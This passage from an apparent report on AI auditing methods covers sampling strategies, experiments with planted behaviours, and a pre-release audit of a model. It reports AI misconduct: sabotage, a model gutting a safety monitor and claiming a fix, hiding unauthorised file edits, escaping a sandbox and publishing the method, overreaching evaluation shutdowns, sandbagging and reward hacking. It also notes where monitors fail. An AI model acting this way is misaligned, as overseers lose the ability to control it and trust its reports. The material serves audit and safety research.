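A simple rule achieved most of this gain. It usually chose the scenario with the highest impact score times observed failure rate, and reached 205 points. A rule that ignored impact reached 166. The 3.5-fold gain over uniform sampling is also partly due to the scoring, which counts every failed trial, including repeated failures of the same scenario. An auditor who wants to find many different problems would probably gain less. Failures were also common. The total was at least 1,057 points, with at most 5 per failure, so over a quarter of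 the trials failed.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, used similar methods for measurement. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has a pass rate, and they wanted to know how many prompts in a test have a pass rate above some threshold. Their greedy method always chooses the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. If the threshold is 90%, a prompt that has passed 10 times out of 20 needs no more sampling, but one that has passed 18 times does. They compared this method with round-robin allocation, which goes through all prompts in turn.

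The greedy method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers on average in two tests of AI agents (15 household tasks in a text-based simulation and 27 web-search questions). It needed fewer than half as many in a comparison of two chatbots on 80 prompts. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the greedy method, so deliberate exploration brought little benefit here.

On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test, where a refusal counts as a pass, neither method was better than round-robin at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests nearly every time, and confirming such a high rate takes many answers. An auditor who initially considers all refusal rates equally likely needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the rate exceeds 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 80%. Adaptive allocation cannot save much when nearly every prompt needs that many answers.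 At thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy method saved 54% to 84% of the budget.

### Measuring a rate with fewer labels

Checking an answer often takes more work than generating it, so active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to help select which answers people should check. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to text-classification tasks such as recognising hate speech. The surrogate estimates how wrong the target model is likely to be on each unlabelled input, and the auditor samples inputs in proportion to this estimate.

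The auditor then weights the results, as in importance sampling, but with a correction for never drawing the same input twice. If the pool has *N* inputs, the budget is *M* labels, and the *m*-th draw had probability *q*, the weight is

*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)·*q*) − 1).

An input drawn with uniform probability gets a weight of 1. An input twice as likely to be drawn gets a weight of about ½ if the pool is much larger than the budget. If the auditor labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1 because there is no sampling bias to correct.

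With the same number of labels, active testing reduced the error by 32% on average compared with random sampling, which would have needed roughly 50% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well as a guide for testing a target model with 70 billion.

The method failed on one set of film reviews when the larger model served as both surrogate and target. Of the 45 inputs on which the target seemed most wrong, 75% had incorrect human labels, so the auditor was spending effort on finding labelling errors. Removing the suspect inputs solved the problem.

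In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same weighting to longer written answers in two ways, but neither did better than uniform sampling. They attribute this to questions on which the surrogate was confident and the target was not. The auditor rarely drew these questions, so they had very large weights when they did appear. Using the surrogate only to sort questions into strata worked better, saving 22.9% of the labels on average. Every question in a stratum then has the same weight, so a single question of this kind has less effect.

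*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving in audits of fairness between social groups. The aim was to estimate, to within 0.02, the difference between two groups in how reliably a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The method fits two small surrogate models to the answers collected so far, one with the largest difference between groups that is consistent with those answers and one with the smallest. The auditor next queries the inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most, which narrows the range of possible differences.

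On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made unfair, the method needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. Most of that 41-fold reduction came from the surrogates rather than the choice of queries. When the researchers fitted the same kind of surrogates to a stratified sample, they needed 457 queries, so choosing the inputs actively reduced the number by a further factor of about three. On GPT-4.1 mini, which judged people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries, stratified sampling needed 1,748, and surrogates fitted to a stratified sample needed 512. With a looser target of 0.05, the method needed 148 queries and stratified sampling 212.

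The surrogates resembled the unfair classifier much more than they resembled GPT-4.1 mini, which may explain part of the difference. On GPT-4.1 mini, the method was also less accurate than simple sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The repeated fitting takes a lot of computation, so the method suits auditors who can make few queries but have ample computing power.

### When only a few positions are informative

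Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Uncovering the Tells* how much audit effort a well-chosen sample could save. They tested whether a model's training data included a given set of documents. At a chosen position in a document, they had the model predict the next token twice, once with related documents placed before the text and once without. The extra context tends to help with unfamiliar text and interfere with memorised text. But it changed the prediction at only about 10% of positions, and the other 90% gave no evidence about whether the documents were in the training data.

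Let ρ be the share of positions that are informative. An auditor who samples *W* positions uniformly gets about ρ*W* informative ones, and so needs about 1/ρ times as many positions as an auditor who knows where the informative ones are. If 16 informative positions are enough and ρ is 0.1, uniform sampling takes about 160 positions.

In tests on 11 models, perfect knowledge of the informative positions reduced the number of queries by a factor of at least 8.8, close to the prediction. An auditor can't have that knowledge without querying every position. The practical method, which chose tokens from word sequences that the document shared with the added context, reduced queries by a factor of about three compared with uniform sampling. The possible reduction is larger when ρ is smaller, but the auditor then has fewer examples from which to learn what an informative position looks like.

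### Choosing which answers to review

Auditors also have to choose which of a model's existing answers to review. They can ask the model whether each answer is correct and review those it rates least likely to be correct. They can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The probe read 32 attention heads while the model judged its own answer, so both methods drew on the same computation.

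When 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe found more errors than the model's own verdict in all six combinations of model and problem set. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. It was largest for Gemma 3 12B on the easier problems, where the probe found 48.7% of the errors and the verdict found 26.3%. In that case, the error rate among the unreviewed answers was 3.3% with the probe, compared with 4.7% with the verdict.

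On the harder problems, the probe improved little on Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict because little improvement was possible. The model got nearly half of these problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about 10.1% of its errors. The probe reached that limit, while selecting answers by the model's own verdict caught 8.0%.

These results also show why auditors should test a ranking at the budget they have. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the easier problems, the two methods ranked the whole set of answers about equally well, but the probe found 9.3 points more errors in the first 5%. When the review covered 20% of answers, the probe's advantage on those problems had disappeared for two of the three models.

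Checks can also be aimed at the errors that would most affect training, rather than at finding the most errors. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to use a limited number of reliable checks during training, when a model can learn to cheat a less reliable automatic check. In one environment, a model could pass a programming test by supplying its own tests. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes, and it does so by cheating, training reinforces it ten times as strongly as it would each of 14 cheating answers in another group. The researchers therefore checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first.

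With a budget for checking a third of the passing answers, this order nearly eliminated cheating on programming problems within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order took about twice as many checks, and 36% to 52% of answers still involved cheating at the end. With a milder penalty for cheating, however, this order did no better than random selection. It also failed when the budget covered 10% of the passing answers, but worked at 20%.

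They also tried checking answers at random, with weights that made the correction right on average. In a second environment, with arithmetic puzzles, this suppressed cheating too, but the trained models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems. For the few cheating answers that the checks caught, the weights increased the penalty from −0.8 to −5.94, which made training erratic. An unbiased estimate can therefore still be a poor choice when individual results matter as well as the average.

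### Why guided search sometimes fails

Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, found no benefit from guidance in a carefully matched comparison. The study varied the wording of short reasoning tasks, for instance by adding an irrelevant number or an instruction to read the question in reverse. After each wrong answer, the guided method became more likely to reuse the same elements of wording. In the clearest test, with 96 queries each, guided sampling produced 14 apparent errors and uniform sampling produced 12. These errors came from 13 different prompts, 12 of which both methods found. A review confirmed that 12 of the 13 prompts had caused real errors.

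The design limited how much guidance could help. Each run had only 24 queries, and early in a run one wrong answer made an element of wording only about 5% more likely to be chosen again. The method also chose tasks at random, so it could not return to a task on which the model did poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive search in general, but better evidence that an auditor should compare any guided method with uniform sampling at the same budget before trusting it.

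A guide for choosing inputs is useful only if it tracks real errors. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports a 512-query search that used a surrogate to look for edits that would change how two models rated research papers. The search improved the surrogate's own score only slightly more than random search did, and had no detectable advantage on the two models. Random variation can also mislead a search. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with settings that should have produced the same answers, but 7.5% of the verdicts switched between right and wrong. An auditor who pursues every first failure will spend some effort on such noise, so it is worth repeating a failed prompt before exploring similar ones.

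Failures also have to be clustered for one to lead an auditor to others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts cause failures, all within a topic of 50 prompts. An auditor who tests 100 prompts at random will find about two failures, and can then find the other 18 or so by testing the remaining 45 or so prompts on that topic. If the failures were scattered, another 45 queries would find about one. *Where World Models Break* (2026) studies models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 queries from a library of 12,016 inputs, an adaptive search reached a preset level of error in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. Clustering probably helps explain the difference.

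An adaptive method can only return to clusters it has already visited. If a trigger is as rare as one prompt in 2,000, the first 100 random prompts will usually miss it, and the method will have no example to guide its search. The auditor then needs another source of prompts, such as an investigator agent that writes its own.

A good guide can also become unreliable when the data change. When Gulati and Wunder trained their probe on one set of mathematics problems and used it on the other, its accuracy fell in all six cases. In five of them, the model's own verdict, which needs no training, was the better guide. Gulati and Wunder also changed the numerical precision and the maximum answer length between the two sets, so the type of problem may not be the only cause of the drop. But an auditor moving from test prompts to real use would also face several changes at once.

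An auditor can limit the damage from a bad guide by choosing some inputs uniformly at random. If a quarter of the queries are chosen this way, every input has at least a quarter of the chance of selection it would have under fully uniform sampling, so no importance weight can exceed 4. The random queries also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and a baseline for judging the guide, but when failures are rare, that baseline requires many queries. For the company's model, 50 random queries would find only one or two failures, too few to tell whether the guide was working.

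## Experiments with planted behaviours

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a behaviour and having the same model audited many times. The share of audits that find the behaviour estimates the detection probability, which is an input to the formulas for dividing a budget. Researchers can also count false alarms by including models with nothing planted, although most of these experiments did not include any.

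### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's exercise with the model that put chocolate in sushi tested human teams on a complete audit. The four teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting mistakes in reward models, and then list all 52 mistakes.

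All three successful teams found the planted behaviour through the training data. Besides using the methods described earlier, the auditors prompted the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Once a team had found the documents about reward-model mistakes, it could read the list of mistakes in them or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them.

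The one team without training data failed, which suggests that access to the data mattered a great deal, but four teams are too few to confirm this. If exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

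### One investigation or many in parallel

Investigator agents can repeat the same auditing game, since each run starts with no memory of the others. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability solved the game in 13% of single runs. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel, with an outer loop to combine their findings, raised the success rate to 42%.

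This result favours fresh starts over longer runs. An agent that has settled on a wrong idea would probably spend extra hours pursuing it. The agents also lost track of their progress in long investigations, which human auditors seldom do. But pooling seems to have fallen short of what independent runs could achieve. If runs were independent and each succeeded 13% of the time, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, and ten runs 75% of the time. If the outer loop pooled many more than four runs, either it discarded some correct findings or the runs tended to fail together. The researchers had also developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

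The same project built an agent that searches broadly by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. This figure is not comparable with the 42% because the agents had different targets and tasks. The broad search saved expert hours on exploration, but some of those hours went to reading the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

A third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of its runs, the test separated models with the behaviour from those without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. For those, an auditor would probably gain more from trying a different approach than from running the same agent again.

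### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Testing a method on a single model cannot show whether it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession. They taught the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To discourage confession, they trained every copy on conversations from which they had removed any admission, and for half the copies they also penalised the original admissions.

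The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, and then had to name ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted one. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. The table gives some of the results.

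| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion it continues raw text with no chat format. None of these techniques helped when the agent had to write its own prompts. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them on the target and returned the results. These versions used the same techniques, so the gain came from the number and variety of the prompts.

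The way the budget was measured favoured the scaffolded tools. Only the agent's own writing counted, so a call that sent 100 prompts to the target used hardly more of the budget than a call that sent one. Auditors with a cap on queries, as outside testers often have, should expect a smaller advantage from these tools.

### How much depends on the training

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely with how the model had learned its behaviour. On models that had learned from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Given the overall average, the success rate on models that had learned from conversations works out to only about 31%. A likely explanation is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will reproduce something like them when it continues raw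 text.

How well white-box tools worked depended even more on the training. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest targets, with success averaging 22.2% across tools. On these models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

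These differences determine how much an auditor learns from a clean result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain behaviour. If one run has an 86.6% chance of finding the behaviour, a run that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 1.5%. If the run has a 22.2% chance, the probability falls only to 8%. An auditor of a real model does not know which kind of training would have produced the behaviour, so cannot tell which calculation applies. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target for this reason.

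### Tools that find different behaviours

A tool with a low average success rate can still be worth using if it finds behaviours that other tools miss. The Petri transcripts lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but they made the agent much better at identifying the habit of deferring to users. They also made it worse at identifying the animal-welfare behaviour. Some behaviours appear more readily over a long conversation than in a single exchange.

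Suppose an auditor has budgeted for two runs and has used one on ordinary chat, which had a 27% chance of finding the deference. If runs are independent, a second run with chat alone would raise the chance of detection to 46%, while a run with the Petri transcripts would raise it to 74%. Switching to the transcripts would lose little on animal welfare, where either choice brings the chance of detection above 97%. In practice, a second chat run may add less than this calculation suggests, because runs with the same method tend to miss the same things.

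The same pattern is clearer in individual cases. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that a model flattered only Anthropic's staff. Scaffolded user sampling found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder concealment training. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the trigger the agent lacked.

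Several tools helped uncover the planted opposition to AI regulation. On the document-trained model with milder concealment training, chat alone succeeded in one of 16 runs, and sparse autoencoder features raised this to eight. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each raised it to 15. An auditor who had used one of these last three tools would gain little on this behaviour by adding another.

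### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model to guess the planted behaviour from the output. Some tools that did well in this test did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

The simplest problem was neglect, as the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In document-trained models, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

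A tool can also divert effort from better work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering, which shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, did more harm. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the agent pursued these false confessions.

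Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The autoencoder tool showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

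An auditor who estimates λ, the rate at which effort produces findings, from a tool's solo performance will therefore tend to set it too high. The success rate of the tool together with its intended user is a better guide. The researchers expect the gap between these two rates to narrow as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by current standards, so a stronger one might use the same tools better, and their ranking could change.

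### Three saboteurs and two benign models

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and an agent that makes ten guesses is not penalised if nine are wrong. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often an auditor would flag a benign model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit methods on five models, two of them benign. The other three had learned to sabotage the company's internal work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The researchers had not trained them to evade an audit.

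An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

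The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging hid those scores, and the overall report omitted the summaries of individual transcripts. For example, if 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is hard to tell from a benign model's 2. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful for choosing which to read. An auditor with few expert hours should therefore spend them on the transcripts with extreme scores, even when the average looks normal.

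Five models are a small sample. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, catching all three saboteurs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

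The saboteurs also sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. He still missed some evidence. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's work.

A saboteur that did slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. The auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, as OpenAI did with its paired coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively. An auditor therefore needs to both read the worst transcripts and compare averages, since doing only one leaves a class of misconduct unexamined.

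### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to all of these experiments is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, or just different from them. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on a single subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. In Anthropic's game, the training data also contained documents that openly discussed the hidden objective. One of the researchers acknowledged in a discussion of the results that this plausibly mattered to every technique they had tried.

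Today's models are also bad at concealing information, so methods that question a model or trick it into revealing its aims may look better in these tests than they would against a system that concealed its aims competently.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method of planting a behaviour affects the result. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to reveal the quirk with four white-box methods.

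The results varied greatly with the training method, even though the models behaved alike. When the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise, it was often harder to detect than when they added it afterwards. It was generally much harder to detect in a second model that had learned it by imitating the first. No other ranking of the training methods was consistent across quirks, tools and types of model. An auditor therefore cannot correct a published success rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

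These findings support the objection as it applies to white-box tools. They provide little evidence about black-box tools, because the researchers deliberately chose models whose ordinary answers did not reveal the quirk.

Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that earlier researchers had trained to answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule about buying cars. The training had damaged the models so much that they gave no explanation when asked why they had made a decision. An auditor learns less from questioning such a model than from questioning a normal model with the same rule.

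The paper proposes checking how closely a test model resembles the original in general knowledge, quality of conversation, written reasoning and internal activity. In its experiments, an investigator agent audited 163 models trained to have a medical bias concerning a patient's race, sex or age. Among models biased by race, a white-box readout revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models biased by sex, it revealed less in those that conversed better (−0.40). Greater realism was thus associated with an easier audit in one case and a harder audit in the other, but these correlations don't establish that realism caused the difference.

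Whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias was a better predictor of success with black-box methods, with a correlation of 0.79. To judge whether a result will carry over to natural behaviours, auditors should perhaps first ask whether real models mention such behaviours in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. If *W*₀ stands for the original model's weights and *W*₁ for the weights after planting, the researcher can use a mixture of the two:

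*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *q*·*W*₁.

In an example with the age bias, setting *q* to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before and made the model otherwise closer to the original. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the test.

Planting a behaviour can also introduce accidental faults. In an early version of AuditBench, about 11% of the examples in the stronger concealment training contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The models learned to invent user replies, which a check found in 20.3% of the investigator's transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Without the correction, an auditor might have wasted effort on this fault, or a tool might have been credited for detecting only that a model was broken.

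The best reply to the objection is that failure to find planted behaviours is stronger evidence about natural ones than success is. An auditor who cannot find an overt planted behaviour has little reason to expect to find a subtle natural one, whereas finding the planted behaviour shows only that the method sometimes works. Failure is still imperfect evidence, because damaged models can be harder to question than undamaged ones.

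### Tests on natural behaviours, and what they cost

Researchers can also test a method on behaviours that nobody planted, if someone has already found them by other means. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already contains the behaviour should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't.

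An earlier large search had found prompts that made the openly released model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour. The model reached 64% of the level it reached when all of those parameters could change for the false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. These results matched the search's findings, and the method did not need a prompt that triggered the behaviour.

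The researchers also planted behaviours that were hard to elicit by ordinary means. Five small models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten techniques, including prefilling, drew out the misconduct no more often from these models than from matched models without the planted behaviour. Limited training, however, distinguished the two models in every pair. A planted behaviour can therefore be hard to find if researchers choose a narrow enough trigger.

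The method shifts the auditor's work from inputs to behaviours. It needs no trigger, but it does need a set of examples for every suspected behaviour and the ability to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. They tested it on only seven AuditBench models, after checking how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour. Such checks matter for any success rate, because it is unfair to count a miss against an audit when the model hardly has the behaviour.

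Building test models can take little computation. Kane and colleagues trained their five small models and five matched controls in about 33 hours on a single graphics processor. Designing and validating a convincing defect takes much more labour. One researcher behind the model with the 52 exploits estimated that it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, about 30% of it on developing the document-training technique, and guessed that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

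Test models are expensive to make, so researchers reuse them. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models and included those 12 in the final results. Anthropic similarly evaluated its investigator agent on a game the agent had already practised on. A developer that wants a reliable estimate of its own audits' detection probability therefore needs to pay for new planted behaviours from time to time and keep them hidden from the people who build the tools.

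## Records of real audits before release

Auditors of a real model have no list of its actual flaws to check their findings against. Their records show how they divided their effort and what they found, and sometimes a later incident reveals what they missed. The best-documented case is the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes the audit and its shortcomings.

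### How Anthropic divided the effort

The broadest part of the audit was automated. Investigator agents ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. The agents could play the user, invent tools, or rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session could contain dozens of conversations with the target. In some sessions the target worked on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. A judge model scored each session on several dozen dimensions, including flattery and helping with fraud.

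There were twice as many sessions as scenarios because two models played the investigator. Anthropic normally gives this role to an older model so that a new model does not grade itself. But Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at drawing out worrying behaviour, so Anthropic ran every scenario with both. The choice of investigator changed the individual findings but not the overall comparison between models. Half of the sessions therefore went to checking the investigator instead of trying new scenarios. That trade-off seems reasonable, since a biased investigator could have distorted every score.

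Anthropic also triaged several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. They found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

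Experts spent many hundreds of hours on the whole assessment and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Anthropic did not break those hours down by method, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each kind of work found per hour, which they would need to know to apply the marginal-value rule.

### What 2,300 sessions could detect

If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, the zero-failure bound on its rate would be 3/2,300, or 0.13%, at 95% confidence. If the behaviour's appearance depended only on the scenario, the two runs of each scenario would count as one, and the bound would be 0.26%.

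Some of the behaviours that worried Anthropic most were much rarer than that. The company found them in earlier versions of Mythos Preview by screening training transcripts and automatically monitoring its staff's use of the model. The last column of the table shows the probability that 2,300 random draws from the same setting would include at least one case.

| Behaviour | Setting | Rate | Chance of at least one case |
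|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access when blocked | Training | about 0.2% | 99% |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | Training | about 0.05% | 68% |
| Succeeding in getting around them | Training | about 0.01% | 21% |
| Trying to get around restrictions on a task | Internal use | below 0.01% | below 21% |
| Clearly dishonest actions | Internal use | below 0.0002% | below 0.5% |
| Covering up a broken rule | Internal use | below 0.0001% | below 0.23% |

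An auditor would need about 3 million random sessions, 1,300 times as many as Anthropic ran, for a 95% chance of seeing a cover-up that happens once in a million sessions. However, Anthropic wrote many of its scenarios to provoke misbehaviour rather than drawing sessions at random. If a set of scenarios made a one-in-a-million behaviour a thousand times more common, 2,300 sessions, about as many as Anthropic ran, would have a 90% chance of catching it.

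This is a good argument for writing scenarios instead of sampling ordinary use, but it holds only if someone can imitate the setting where the behaviour occurs. Anthropic's automated audit had difficulty imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents happened.

### The 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as the tests it ran during training suggested the model was ready. Because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training, the company let only a small group use the first deployable version for 24 hours, and gave the model no access to internal coding tools during that time. Anthropic wanted to find out whether the model might act against it from inside the company's systems.

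Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, and a variant in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested;
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and of whether it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous capabilities;
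- a measurement of how well it could reason without writing anything down;
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents, with monitoring;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The teams found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The teams recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

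The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the file history. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all users' similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In a later behavioural test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

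Anthropic gives three explanations for why the check missed such behaviour. First, the automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are too rare to find without many transcripts. Second, only a small group used the model, which limited the variety of work it did. Third, the 24-hour limit encouraged the testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

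Extending the check from 24 hours to a week would have solved only part of this. Testers would have had time to look for subtler failures, but seven times as many transcripts would still have been far too few to catch a one-in-a-million behaviour reliably, and a small group would still have given the model less varied work than the whole company did. Better preparation might help more. Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse the tests on an even earlier version of the model to fix technical problems, and it is building more tests that run inside the tools its staff use. Doing this work beforehand would leave more of the 24 hours for testing.

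IST goes further and argues that developers should rely mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring instead of tests before release. The case partly supports this, since monitored use exposed problems the check had missed, but it did so by giving the model real opportunities to do damage. Anthropic considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from the model as very low but higher than for its earlier models. In it, the company also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

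### Many scenarios or one behaviour

The 2,300 sessions resembled those of Petri, which spreads its effort over many scenarios. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, instead concentrates on one behaviour that a researcher describes. A language model works out what would count as an example of that behaviour. Bloom then writes and runs many scenarios that might trigger it, and a judge scores how often and how strongly it appears.

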